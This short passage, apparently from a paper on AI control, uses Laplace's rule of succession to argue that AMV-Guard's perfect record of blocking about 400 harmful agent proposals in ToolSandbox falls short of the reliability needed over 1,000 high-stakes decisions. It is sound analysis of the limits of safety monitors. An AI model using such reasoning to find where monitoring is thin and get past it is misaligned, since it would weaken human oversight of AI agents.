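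In ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard stopped all of about 400 harmful proposals, but even this perfect result would not be enough when a mistake can be fatal. By Laplace's formula, the chance that AMV-Guard would miss the next harmful proposal is about 1 in 400, assuming that proposal resembles the earlier ones. Surviving 1,000 decisions requires an average risk per decision nearer 1 in 20,000, so AMV-Guard would need a far longer record unless harmful proposals were rare.
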